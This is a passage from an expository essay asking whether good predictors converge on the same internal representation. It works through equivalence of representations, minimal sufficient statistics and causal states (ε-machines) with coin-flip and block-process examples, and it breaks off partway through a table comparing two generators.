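# Do All Good Predictors Converge on the Same Internal Representation of the World?

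## What does it mean for two predictors to have the same representation?

A predictor takes an input, or a history of observations, and outputs probabilities for something it has not yet seen. For example, a weather model might turn today's pressure readings into a 30 percent chance of rain, and a language model turns the start of a text into a probability for every possible next word. The probabilities a predictor assigns to the possible outcomes, given its input, are its predictive distribution. Most predictors compute an intermediate quantity from the input and make the prediction from that quantity, which is the predictor's representation of the input. In a neural network, the representation is usually a list of numbers, the activations of the units (artificial neurons) in one layer.

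Here, "representation" means an internal encoding, as it does in engineering. Philosophers of mind usually also require something that makes a state about dogs in particular, rather than about everything that triggers it, including the occasional horse in bad light. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) separates the two senses and argues that similar encodings in two models do not determine what either model represents. Convergence is primarily a question about encodings, and researchers can study it without a theory of what makes a state be about one thing rather than another.

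Two predictive distributions are easy to compare because the outcomes have fixed names. We can check, for example, whether both predictors give heads a probability of 0.6. Internal units have no such names, which makes the relation between representations and outputs asymmetric, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, their survey of comparison methods. If two networks' outputs clearly differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final step alone accounts for the difference. But networks with similar outputs may still have dissimilar representations.

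The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised the general point in 1975, with the thesis that every scientific theory has a rival that fits all the same observations, contradicts it elsewhere, and differs in more than terminology. He left open whether the thesis is true, and Johannesson (2022) proved it for a large class of formal theories in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*. Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, ask about convergence because they hope to find human concepts inside those systems. If the concepts are there, interpreting an AI would come down to "reading off a shared map", in the words of *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay skeptical of that hope.

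### Three predictors for one coin

A coin has an unknown chance of heads, p. Before the first flip, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible (a uniform prior). Someone flips the coin three times, which can produce eight sequences, from TTT to HHH. The task is to predict the fourth flip.

For a given p, any particular sequence with k heads has probability p^k (1−p)^(3−k), whatever the order of the flips. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the fourth flip is heads as a ratio of two averages over p:

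∫ p^(k+1) (1−p)^(3−k) dp ÷ ∫ p^k (1−p)^(3−k) dp = (k+1)/5

With no heads so far the best prediction is 1/5, with one head 2/5, with two 3/5, and with three 4/5.

We can build three predictors. The sequence predictor stores all three flips, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so HTH becomes (1, 0, 1). The count predictor stores only the number of heads, here 2. The probability predictor stores the final probability, here 0.6. For each of the eight sequences, all three output the same probability, and under the uniform prior no predictor can do better on average.

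Entropy measures, in bits, how much each predictor stores. An outcome of probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits of surprise, and a variable's entropy is its average surprise, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pin down its value. Under a uniform prior, the number of heads k in n flips takes each of its n+1 possible values with equal probability, a fact that *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses in its own coin example. For three flips, k is therefore 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/4 each, and its entropy is exactly 2 bits. Of the eight possible sequences, TTT and HHH have probability 1/4 each and the six mixed sequences have probability 1/12 each, so the entropy of the sequence is about 2.79 bits. The sequence predictor thus stores about 0.79 bits more than the count predictor, and these extra bits record the order of the flips.

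The mutual information between two variables is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Before anyone sees the first three flips, the fourth is equally likely to be heads or tails, so its entropy is 1 bit. Once k is known, the remaining entropy is 0.72 bits if k is 0 or 3 and 0.97 bits if k is 1 or 2, an average of 0.85. So k has about 0.15 bits of mutual information with the fourth flip. The full sequence has the same 0.15 bits, because the order of the flips adds no information about the fourth once the count is known. All three predictors therefore store the same amount of information about the fourth flip, although one stores considerably more about the past.

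### A ladder of equivalence

Whether these three representations are "the same" depends on which differences we ignore. The usual precise definition picks a kind of transformation and counts two representations as equivalent if some transformation of that kind turns one into the other. Klabunde and colleagues list the kinds in common use, most of which nest inside one another and so can be ordered from strict to loose. The table below follows this order and shows how each kind can rewrite the sequence predictor's three numbers (x₁, x₂, x₃). Each kind except the last also preserves everything that the kinds below it preserve.

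| Allowed map | The three flips, rewritten | What the map preserves | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical numbers) | (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Everything | Nothing |
| Permutation of units | (x₃, x₂, x₁) | The axes, up to their order | Which unit holds which flip |
| Rotation or reflection | ((x₁+x₂)/√2, (x₂−x₁)/√2, x₃) | Distances and angles | The axes |
| Invertible linear map | (x₁, x₁+x₂, x₁+x₂+x₃) | Linear readouts | Distances and angles |
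| Any one-to-one map | 4x₁+2x₂+x₃, a number from 0 to 7 | The partition, and so the information | Linear readouts |
| Any function, one way only | x₁+x₂+x₃, the count k | Part of the information | The partition, which may become coarser |

Hardly anyone requires identical numbers, since the numbering of a network's units is arbitrary. A permutation changes that numbering but not what each unit represents. A rotation mixes the units' contents, so in the table's example two of them now hold blends of the first and second flips. Whether that matters depends on the use. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) in which one axis runs from "dark" to "bright", and a rotation would destroy this property, which the designers wanted. But a rotation leaves the distance between any two inputs unchanged, so the eight sequences still sit at the corners of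 a cube of the same size.

Invertible linear maps can change the cube's shape, but they preserve every linear readout, meaning anything that can be computed as a weighted sum of the units plus a constant. In the original coordinates, HTT and TTH both lie at distance 1 from TTT. In the running totals of the table's fourth row, HTT lies at distance √3 and TTH still at 1. The prediction is a linear readout, and its weights change to compensate for the map. It is 0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.2 in the original coordinates, and 0.2 times the last unit plus 0.2 in the running totals. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) describe the same compensation inside networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. If a layer's activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, the output doesn't change. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not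 all solutions are created equal*, give an extreme example of this kind of freedom in two-layer linear networks, which have no nonlinear step. Their network learned to place items in a hierarchy, and they found optimal weights for which the hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

At the next level down, the code 4x₁+2x₂+x₃ packs the three flips into a single number. All three flips can be recovered from that number, but no weighted sum can recover the prediction. The prediction is 1/5 for TTT (code 0) and 2/5 for both TTH (code 1) and THT (code 2). No straight line passes through those values, so the predictor needs a lookup table. A representation partitions its inputs by grouping those it gives the same value. The code keeps the original partition, in which each sequence has its own group. Mutual information with any other variable depends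 only on the partition, so two representations with the same partition carry the same information, even if they arrange it differently. Johannesson quotes a similar example from Quine about words. If you swap "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics text, the new text contradicts the old one, but an ordinary reader would call it the same theory under other names.

On the last rung, one representation is a function of the other but not the reverse, as the count is a function of the sequence. Wentworth and Lorell look for natural latents, which are hidden variables that one modeler can always recover from another's. They express "is a function of" through conditional entropy, the entropy that remains in one variable after one learns another. The count has zero entropy given the sequence, while the sequence has 0.79 bits given the count. This definition also allows for approximate cases,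 since an entropy of 0.01 bits means that one variable is very nearly a function of the other. If the conditional entropy is zero in both directions, the partitions match and the two representations are one rung higher.

Of the three coin predictors, the count and the probability share a partition into four groups and the relative distances between those groups. The map from k to (k+1)/5 divides all distances by five and shifts the whole set by 0.2. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, place maps that combine rotation, shift and uniform scaling on their own rung between rotations and general linear maps. Such maps preserve angles and ratios of distances but not absolute size. The sequence predictor matches the other two only on the bottom rung.

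### Choosing a rung

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) says that one comparison refines another if its result determines the other's result. All the distances among a set of inputs determine which distances are longer than which, and that order determines each input's nearest neighbors. A map that stretches long distances more than short ones, while keeping their order, changes the geometry but leaves every input's nearest neighbors the same. The comparisons don't form a single ladder, however, because for some pairs neither result determines the other. One such pair is the nearest-neighbor lists and the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, but an input can have several links, and a list of links without their lengths doesn't determine which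 is shortest. The neighbor lists don't determine the tree either, so two networks can pass either test and fail the other. Shi and colleagues trace several recent disagreements about whether networks converge to studies that tested different points in this ordering.

Looser definitions of "the same representation" are easier to satisfy, sometimes far too easy. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity score that ignores all invertible linear maps becomes useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs to compare. The coin example has eight possible inputs. If two networks with eight units each encode these inputs as eight linearly independent vectors, an invertible linear map between the two encodings always exists, even if one of the networks has random weights, so finding that they agree "up to a linear map" would not be evidence that they had learned the same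 representation.

Strict definitions of sameness have the opposite problem, because they can mistake an arbitrary feature of the coordinates for a real finding. Yao and colleagues argue that a network's architecture limits how strict the definition can be. Their example is attention, where a language model decides how much each earlier word matters by multiplying a "query" vector with "key" vectors. In basic attention, one can apply any invertible linear map to the queries and a compensating map to the keys, and the model still computes exactly the same function. The angle between two keys therefore depends on the particular weights, so a claim about the function shouldn't rely on it.

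Kornblith and colleagues nonetheless prefer a strict criterion, under which two representations count as the same only if they differ by no more than a rotation and uniform scaling. Their reason is how networks are trained. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its error, and it is sensitive to the scale of the different directions in a representation. Networks that start from different random weights also tend to develop similar directions of greatest variation, and a score that doesn't account for scale would not capture this regularity. The two positions are compatible because one concerns what a function permits and the other concerns what training tends to produce, so the right criterion depends on which of these one is asking about.

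### Three questions in one

"Do all good predictors converge?" therefore breaks into separate questions, and they can have different answers.

One question is whether the representations contain the same information, which concerns the two loosest rungs. Equal predictions do not guarantee this. In the coin example, the sequence predictor keeps 0.79 bits that the count predictor discards. But any representation that gives the right probabilities must distinguish inputs that call for different probabilities, so the probability predictor's number is a function of any perfect predictor's representation.

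Another question is whether the geometry is the same, meaning the distances, the angles, and what a weighted sum can read out. Correct predictions constrain this much less. If we add a fourth unit to the sequence predictor that holds 100 times the first flip, and give it zero weight in the readout, the predictions stay the same, but the distances now depend almost entirely on the first flip. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that a broad class of such function-preserving changes reduces to adding, duplicating and scaling features. They built networks that compute exactly the same function, which solves the small logical task XOR ("one or the other but not both"), but whose tables of similarities between inputs were nearly uncorrelated. Claims of convergence in large networks, such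 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024, are mostly about geometry, and Yao and colleagues object that the hypothesis never specifies which transformations should be ignored.

Even if one representation is best in theory, training may not reach it. Training may also tend to produce one geometry among many that predict equally well. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, the optimal solutions include the elephant, but those with the smallest weights (the lowest sum of squares) all have the same hidden representation up to rotation or reflection. A training process that tends toward small weights would therefore produce that representation, even though others predict just as well. Whether a given process has this tendency is an empirical question that one trained network cannot answer. Yao and colleagues say researchers should find the same geometry across random starts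 and training runs before they attribute it to anything more general than a single run.

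## Does the best possible prediction fix a unique summary of the data?

The number of heads in three flips allows as good a prediction of the fourth flip as the full sequence does, and it is a smaller summary. Since the 1920s, statisticians have studied how far one can shrink a data set without losing anything useful. Under mild conditions, everyone who shrinks it as far as possible ends up with the same summary, though they may label it differently. But a predictor can be optimal without shrinking its data at all, so this result covers only some good predictors.

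### Sufficient statistics

A statistic is any function of the data, such as an average or a maximum. A parameter is an unknown quantity that determines how likely each possible data set is, such as the coin's chance of heads, p. According to Cosma Shalizi's notes *Sufficient Statistics* (2025), R. A. Fisher noticed in 1920 that a single statistic can contain all the information in the data about a parameter, and in 1922 he named this property sufficiency.

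A statistic T is sufficient for a parameter θ if, given the value of T, the probabilities of the possible data sets are the same for every θ. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, and three flips gave one head. The sequence was HTT, THT or TTH. Each has probability p(1−p)², so given the count, each has probability 1/3 whatever p is. Someone who knows only the count could roll a die to choose among the three sequences, and the invented data would follow the same distribution as the real data. So the order of the flips gives no further information about p. *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation* (Lehmann and Scheffé, 1950) credits this argument to Paul Halmos and Leonard Savage. *A Characterization of Sufficiency* (Bahadur, 1955) proves a converse for many estimation problems. If rules that use only T can always do as well as rules that use all the data, then T is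 sufficient.

In practice, people usually check sufficiency with the factorization criterion. Write f_θ(x) for the probability of the data x when the parameter is θ (or the probability density, if the data are continuous). T is sufficient exactly when

f_θ(x) = g_θ(T(x)) · h(x)

for some functions g and h, where h does not involve θ. For three flips with k heads, f is p^k (1−p)^(3−k), which depends on the data only through k, and h is simply 1.

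*Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (Cavalcante and Patriota, 2026) gives an example in which the factor h matters. A single observation takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities θ/3, 2θ/3, (1−θ)/3 and 2(1−θ)/3. It is enough to record whether the value was one of the first two. With this summary, g is θ or 1−θ, and h is 1/3 or 2/3. The value 2 is twice as likely as the value 1 under every θ, so seeing a 2 instead of a 1 is no evidence about θ.

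### The smallest sufficient statistic

Most models have many sufficient statistics. For the coin, the whole sequence is sufficient, and so is the count together with the first flip. Adding any statistic to a sufficient one gives another sufficient statistic, as the lecture notes *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* (MIT, 2003) point out. A statistic is minimal sufficient if it is sufficient and can be computed from every other sufficient statistic.

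Lehmann and Scheffé showed how to construct one by putting two data points x and y in the same group if the likelihood ratio f_θ(x)/f_θ(y) is the same for every θ. T(x) is then the group that contains x. For two coin sequences with k and m heads, the ratio is (p/(1−p))^(k−m), which is constant only if k = m, so there is one group for each of the four possible counts. In the four-value example, the values 1 and 2 share a group because their likelihood ratio is always 1/2, but 1 and 3 don't because theirs is θ/(1−θ), which changes with θ.

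The proof is short if the data are discrete and we leave out data points that are impossible under every θ. To show that T is sufficient, we choose one representative r from each group. Every x in a group satisfies f_θ(x) = c(x) · f_θ(r), where c(x) does not depend on θ. Since r depends only on the group, this is the factorization above, with f_θ(r) as g and c as h.

To show that T is minimal, let S be any sufficient statistic, so that f_θ(x) = g_θ(S(x)) · h(x). If S(x) = S(y), then g cancels from the ratio f_θ(x)/f_θ(y) and leaves h(x)/h(y), which does not involve θ. So x and y are in the same group, which means T(x) = T(y). T is therefore a function of S.

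Minimal sufficient statistics are unique up to a one-to-one map between their values, because any two of them, T and T′, are functions of each other. This puts them on the rung of the previous section's ladder where two representations share a partition. The theorem does not constrain distances, angles or linear readouts, so a minimal predictor for the coin could store the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 as the numbers 17, 4, 90 and −2.

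Continuous data need more care, because changing a density at a single point doesn't change any probability. Cavalcante and Patriota use this fact to construct a counterexample to a version of the ratio test printed in several textbooks. They take two or more draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, for which the sum is sufficient. For each θ they set the density to zero at one point, choosing the points so that every possible sample has density zero under some θ. This leaves all probabilities unchanged, but the ratio of the densities at two different samples is never constant in θ, so the textbook test wrongly identifies the whole sample as minimal sufficient. Comparing ratios only over a countable set of parameter values, such as the rational numbers, avoids the problem, because countably many single points still have total probability zero. Lehmann and Scheffé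 already included this restriction in their 1950 proof. Uniqueness then holds except on a set of data that has probability zero under every θ.

A minimal sufficient statistic also has to exist. The MIT notes prove that one does, in a slightly more abstract form due to Bahadur, whenever all the distributions in the model have densities with respect to one common measure. This covers nearly every model in ordinary use. Hasegawa and Perlman (1973), in *On the Existence of a Minimal Sufficient Subfield*, explain why one may not exist in other models. The natural way to find the smallest sufficient summary is to keep only the information that all sufficient summaries share. If there are countably many of them, the shared information is itself sufficient (given a technical condition), but if there are uncountably many, it may not be. T. S. Pitcher constructed a model without a minimal sufficient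 statistic in 1957, and Landers and Rogge gave further counterexamples in 1972. Landers (1974), in *Minimal Sufficient Statistics for Families of Product Measures*, proved under regularity conditions that a countable collection of independent experiments has a minimal sufficient statistic if and only if each experiment has one. A digital predictor has only finitely many possible inputs, so a minimal sufficient statistic always exists in its case.

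### Completeness and the other Lehmann–Scheffé result

The name "Lehmann–Scheffé theorem" usually refers to a different uniqueness result, about estimates rather than summaries. An estimator is a function of the data used to guess an unknown quantity. It is unbiased if its average over all possible data sets equals the true value, whatever θ is. A statistic T is complete if the only function of T that averages zero under every θ is the zero function.

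Suppose T is sufficient and complete, and u(T) and v(T) are both unbiased estimators of the same quantity. Their difference is a function of T with mean zero under every θ, so it is zero by completeness. The quantity therefore has at most one unbiased estimator based on T. That estimator has the smallest variance of all unbiased estimators of the quantity, because replacing any other one with its average given T keeps it unbiased and never increases its variance.

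With the coin, for example, we could estimate p(1−p) from three flips by answering 1 if the first flip is heads and the second tails, and 0 otherwise. This estimate is unbiased but crude. Averaging it over the possible orders for each count gives 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 0 for zero, one, two and three heads. For a fair coin, this reduces the variance by a factor of nine, from 3/16 to 1/48. Averaging any other unbiased estimate in the same way gives the same four numbers, because the count is complete. The expected value of a function of the count is a polynomial in p of degree at most three, and it can be zero for every p only if the function is zero at all four counts.

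Completeness also implies minimality. Let T be a complete sufficient statistic and U a minimal sufficient statistic. Because U is minimal, it is a function of T. Take a bounded one-to-one function φ of T (one exists for any statistic made up of finitely many numbers). The average of φ(T) given U does not depend on θ, because U is sufficient. Subtracting this average from φ(T) leaves a function of T that averages zero under every θ, and by completeness it is zero. Thus φ(T) is a function of U, and since φ is one-to-one, so is T. T and U are therefore functions of each other and have the same partition. Lecture notes from KTH, a Swedish university, call this result Bahadur's theorem, and notes from the University of Toronto call it the Lehmann–Scheffé theorem.

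A minimal sufficient statistic need not be complete. Suppose we take n ≥ 2 independent draws from a uniform distribution between θ and θ+1. The density of the sample is 1 if θ lies between the maximum minus 1 and the minimum, and 0 otherwise. Two samples allow the same values of θ only if they have the same minimum and the same maximum, so this pair is minimal sufficient. But the difference between the maximum and the minimum has mean (n−1)/(n+1) for every θ. Subtracting that constant gives a function of the pair that has mean zero for every θ but is not itself zero, so the pair is not complete. With three draws, the minimum minus 1/4 and the maximum minus 3/4 are both unbiased estimators of θ. For the sample 5.2, 5.5, 5.8 they give 4.95 and 5.05. Lehmann and Scheffé proved that in this model no function of θ except a constant has an unbiased estimator whose variance is smallest for every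 θ. So the minimal summary is unique even though θ has no best unbiased estimator. Minimality is the property that matters for whether predictors converge, and completeness is only one way to establish it.

### From parameters to predictions

A predictor doesn't have to estimate a parameter, but the construction still works if we replace θ with the target Y, the outcome to be predicted. Two inputs x and x′ then belong to the same group if P(x | y)/P(x′ | y) is the same for every outcome y. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is P(y | x)/P(y | x′) times a factor that does not depend on y, so P(y | x)/P(y | x′) must also be constant. That constant is 1 because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. Two inputs therefore belong to the same group exactly when they have the same predictive distribution.

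The map from an input to its correct predictive distribution is therefore minimal sufficient for the target. John Wentworth applies the same fact to parameters in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021) and calls it the "Minimal Map Theorem". In that setting, the minimal summary of the data is the posterior distribution, which gives the probabilities of the parameter values given the data. If the target is the entire future of a sequence, the groups of inputs with the same predictive distribution are the causal states.

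Predictors that disagree can still share this partition. Two forecasters with different priors for the coin will usually give different probabilities for the fourth flip. But if each prior allows at least two values of p strictly between 0 and 1, each additional head raises the predicted chance of another. The four possible head counts then lead to four different predictions, so both forecasters group the sequences by number of heads.

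Statisticians have also studied problems that have both an unknown parameter and a target to predict. They call a summary of the data prediction sufficient, or adequate, if it is sufficient for the parameter and if, given the summary, the rest of the data carries no further information about the target. Takeuchi and Akahira (1975), in *Characterizations of Prediction Sufficiency (Adequacy) in Terms of Risk Functions*, compared this definition with a test that a summary passes if a forecaster who has only the summary can match the average loss of one who has all the data. Every prediction-sufficient summary passes. The converse holds if the loss may depend on the parameter. If the loss depends only on the forecast and the outcome, a summary can pass without being sufficient for the parameter, although the rest of the data still carries no further information about the target. Torgersen (1977),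 in *Prediction Sufficiency When the Loss Function Does Not Depend on The Unknown Parameter*, found the exact conditions for passing in this second case, which replace sufficiency for the parameter with a weaker "partial sufficiency".

Suppose someone flips two coins three times each, the coins' chances of heads are unknown and unrelated, and the target is the next flip of the first coin. A forecaster needs only the number of heads from the first coin. That number holds no information about the second coin, so it cannot be sufficient for both chances. Optimal prediction therefore requires representing only the information in the data that bears on the target, not everything the data could teach about the world.

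### How the loss changes the summary

So far the predictor has had to give correct probabilities, but an easier task needs less information. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) calls a representation Bayes-sufficient for a given loss if some function of it always produces a best possible answer under that loss. If every input has only one best answer, the minimal representation groups inputs by that answer and is again unique up to a one-to-one map.

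Suppose we only have to guess whether the fourth flip will be heads or tails, and we lose a point if we are wrong. If the first three flips had zero or one head, the best guess is tails. Otherwise, it is heads. The minimal summary therefore has two groups, each with probability 1/2, and an entropy of 1 bit.

The table below sets this summary beside the full sequence and the count from the previous section, and beside the first flip alone.

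| Stored summary | Groups | Entropy (bits) | Information about the fourth flip (bits) | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three flips | 8 | 2.79 | 0.15 | 70% |
| Number of heads | 4 | 2.00 | 0.15 | 70% |
| Which face came up more often | 2 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 70% |
| First flip only | 2 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 67% |

The majority face is as good as the full sequence for guessing, but not for giving probabilities. Someone who knows only the majority face must give it probability 0.7, when the right number is sometimes 0.6 and sometimes 0.8. This increases the log loss, which is log₂(1/q) bits when the actual outcome had been given probability q. The average loss is 0.88 bits with the majority face and 0.85 with the count. The first flip also has an entropy of 1 bit, but it is insufficient for either task.

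Sevetlidis works out the minimal representation for the common losses. Log loss requires the whole predictive distribution, as does any other strictly proper scoring rule, which has its best expected value only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Squared error requires only the mean. For example, one day may be almost certain to bring 5 mm of rain, while another is equally likely to bring none or 10 mm. A forecaster minimizing squared error can treat the two days alike, but one minimizing log loss must keep them apart. Language models usually train on log loss, so optimal prediction requires the finest of these partitions.

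When two guesses are equally good, there may be no single minimal representation. Suppose we guess the third flip after seeing two. If those were one head and one tail, both faces are equally likely, so we can group the mixed sequences with TT and guess tails, or with HH and guess heads. Both groupings allow optimal guesses, and neither can be made coarser without making some guesses worse, yet neither is a function of the other. Log loss removes this ambiguity because the mixed sequences then have their own best prediction, a probability of 1/2.

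### Summaries of fixed size

A minimal sufficient statistic can be much smaller than the data. For 1,000 flips of the coin, under the same uniform prior, the sequence has an entropy of about 726 bits and the count has just under 10. Other models allow much less compression. The table below shows what one must store for n ≥ 2 independent observations.

| Model | Minimal sufficient statistic | Numbers to store | Complete? |
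|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with unknown p | Number of heads | 1 | Yes |
| Normal, unknown mean and variance | Sum and sum of squares | 2 | Yes |
| Uniform from θ to θ+1 | Minimum and maximum | 2 | No |
| Cauchy with unknown center | All observations, sorted | n | No |

The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve, but extreme values are so common that it has no mean. If its center is θ, the density of a sample of n observations is proportional to the product of the terms 1/(1 + (xⱼ−θ)²). The ratio of the densities of two such samples is therefore one polynomial in θ divided by another, both of degree 2n. Lehmann and Scheffé showed that this ratio is constant in θ only if the polynomials have the same roots, which happens only if the two samples contain the same numbers in some order. An optimal predictor can therefore discard only the order of the observations.

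The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, from the 1930s, shows that the Cauchy distribution is typical and the coin is special. Suppose we draw independent observations from one distribution, and a summary of fixed dimension stays sufficient however many observations we add. Under certain conditions, the distribution must then belong to an exponential family, which means that it has the form

f_θ(x) = h(x) · exp(η₁(θ)t₁(x) + … + η_D(θ)t_D(x)) / Z(θ)

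where Z(θ) makes the total probability 1. The summary consists of the D sums of t₁, …, t_D over the observations. For the coin, D is 1 and t₁(x) is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. For the normal distribution, the two functions are x and x².

The theorem requires that the range of possible observations not depend on the parameter. The uniform model violates this condition, so a pair of numbers can be enough even though the model is not an exponential family. Pitman noted in 1936 that such cases need separate treatment. The theorem also requires the summary to be a reasonably smooth function of the data. Without that condition it would be false, because one can pack any list of numbers into a single number, as the code 4x₁+2x₂+x₃ did with three flips.

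*Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* extends the result to observations that come from different distributions. If D numbers summarize many independent observations, all but at most D of the observations must follow the exponential form. Wentworth also allows observations that influence one another, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others. Some neighbors of each exception then count as exceptions too, which raises the limit to about 36D for a circuit of simple logic gates. Wentworth concludes that most useful abstractions, meaning small summaries of large systems, should roughly have this form.

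A neural network layer has a fixed number of units. As the network reads more data from a source outside the exponential families, no smooth summary in that layer can stay exactly sufficient, so the network has to compress the data and loses some accuracy.

### Sufficient without being minimal

Trained networks often keep more information than their task requires. Sevetlidis trained image networks to recognize the biological family of a plant or animal, using photographs of 277 species from 40 families. A linear classifier could then identify the species from the networks' representations 43 percent of the time when the representation had 512 units and 32 percent of the time when it had 64. But the networks had started from weights trained on other images, and with those weights, before any family training, the classifier was right 46 percent of the time. Most of the extra information therefore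 seems to have been left over from the starting weights rather than added by family training.

Sevetlidis found further support for this in an experiment on artificial data, where the minimal representation was known exactly. The networks learned a two-way classification, and a separate five-valued variable had no effect on the correct class. A classifier recovered this variable from a narrow representation 20 percent of the time, which is chance. It succeeded 31 percent of the time from a wide representation and 35 percent from a wide network with random weights. So the tight limit on size made the irrelevant variable unrecoverable by the classifier, while training without that limit left it partly recoverable.

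Removing such a surplus does not improve predictions, so different predictors can keep different ones. In the coin example, suppose one predictor stores the count and the first flip, and another stores the count and the third flip. Both give perfect probabilities, and both representations have an entropy of about 2.46 bits. But neither is a function of the other, so they fail to match even on the lowest rung of the ladder. Optimal prediction requires only that each representation be sufficient, which guarantees that we can compute the count from either one. Their partitions would have to agree only if both were also minimal, and log loss does not reward minimality.

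## Does predicting a sequence fix a unique internal state?

A system that predicts a sequence could store the whole past, but different pasts often lead to the same expectations about the future, and it can treat those pasts as one state without predicting any worse. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that a predictor that merges as many pasts as it can in this way has a unique set of internal states, up to relabeling. The theorem applies to states that summarize the past. A model that only has to generate the sequence can be smaller, and several different models can be equally small.

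### Causal states and the ε-machine

Two histories are in the same causal state if every string of future symbols, of any length, is as likely to follow one as the other. Take a process that produces 0s and 1s in blocks of three. The first two symbols of a block are fair coin flips and the third repeats the first, so every block is 000, 010, 101 or 111. Nothing marks where a block begins, but an observer can work it out from a long history, because an observer who guesses wrong will eventually find a supposed block whose first and third symbols differ.

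This process has five causal states:

| Causal state | Share of the time | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A block is about to start | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The block began with 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The block began with 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A repeated 0 is due | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A repeated 1 is due | 1/6 | 1 | 1/2 |

Someone who wanted to predict only the next symbol could merge the top three rows, because they all give it a probability of 1/2. That leaves three groups with an entropy of 1.25 bits. But a block that began with 0 and one that began with 1 continue differently two symbols later, so predicting the whole future takes all five causal states, which have an entropy of 2.25 bits. This entropy is called the statistical complexity of the process. In Shalizi and Crutchfield's picture, we reach the causal states by grouping histories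 by their probabilities for the next symbol, then splitting the groups by the next two symbols, then by the next three, and so on. Here the splitting stops after two symbols. In other processes it never stops, and there can be infinitely many causal states.

The ε-machine of a process consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving between them. In the example, the state "a block is about to start" leads to "the block began with 0" or "the block began with 1", each with probability 1/2. From "the block began with 0", either symbol leads to "a repeated 0 is due", and the repeated 0 leads back to the first state.

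In every ε-machine, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. If all futures have the same probabilities after two histories, so do the futures that begin with a 1. Dividing these probabilities by the probability of the 1 gives the probabilities of what follows the 1, so those are also the same for both histories.

Language models train on predicting the next symbol. Whether the three coarser groups are enough for this depends on how the predictor updates its state. Someone who knows only that the next symbol is a fair flip, and then sees a 1, can't tell whether another fair flip follows or a repeated symbol is due. Suppose a predictor always gives the right probabilities for the next symbol, and computes each new state from its previous state and the latest symbol. Its state then determines the probability of any longer string, because we can feed in the string one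 symbol at a time and multiply the probabilities. Such a predictor must keep all the causal states apart, even though we test it only on the next symbol. A language model with attention can use the whole text at every step, so this argument does not apply to the layer from which it computes its prediction.

### Why the causal states are unique

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states predict futures of any length as well as the full history does. They also prove that no other grouping of histories that predicts equally well has a lower entropy, and that any such grouping with the same entropy is a relabeling of the causal states, except on a set of histories with probability zero.

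Causal states match the full history by definition, since a history and its causal state give the same probabilities. The other two results rest on the refinement lemma. Suppose a rival grouping puts histories from two causal states into one group. The group's predictive distribution is then a weighted average of two different distributions. The entropy of such a mixture is always higher than the average entropy of its parts, so the rival grouping leaves more uncertainty about the future than necessary. In the block process, a history leaves one bit of uncertainty about the next two symbols whether the block began with 0 or 1. Merging the two cases makes all four continuations equally likely and raises the uncertainty to two bits. A grouping that predicts as well as the causal states can therefore differ from them only by splitting them further.

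So the causal state S is a function of the rival's state R. A function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable itself, so H(S) ≤ H(R), which proves minimality. For uniqueness, we can write the mutual information between S and R in two ways:

H(S) − H(S | R) = H(R) − H(R | S)

H(S | R) is zero because S is a function of R. If R and S also have the same entropy, H(R | S) must be zero too, so R is a function of S and the two groupings are the same.

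In the example, an endless past of only 0s illustrates the exception for probability zero. Two optimal predictors could treat this past differently because it doesn't show where the blocks begin, but it has no chance of occurring.

The causal states are thus the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for predicting the future. As with the coin, an optimal predictor may store more than this minimum, such as the middle symbol of the last finished block. The theorems assume that the process is stationary (its probabilities do not change over time), that time and symbols are discrete, and that the predictor uses only the sequence's own past.

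### Two generators for one process

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) defines a world model as a system with hidden states that reproduces how an environment responds to an agent's actions. They want to test AI agents in simulated environments, and ask how small a simulation can be if the agent must never be able to tell it from the real environment. The usual way to shrink such a model is to merge states that have the same chance of producing each output and of moving to each group of merged states. Rosas and colleagues find that this does not in general produce a unique smallest model.

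Merging hidden states that behave the same way can stop before it reaches the smallest model. For example, a model of a fair coin might pick one of two hidden states at random before every flip, with a 90 percent chance of heads in one state and a 10 percent chance in the other. The flips are fair and independent, so one state would be enough, but the two states can't be merged because they give different chances of heads.

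Several models can also tie for the fewest possible states. The table below shows two generators, each with hidden states A and B, that start in either state with probability 1/2. It lists what happens in state A. State B works the same way with the symbols 0 and 1 exchanged.

| In state A, the generator | 70/30 model | 60/40 model |
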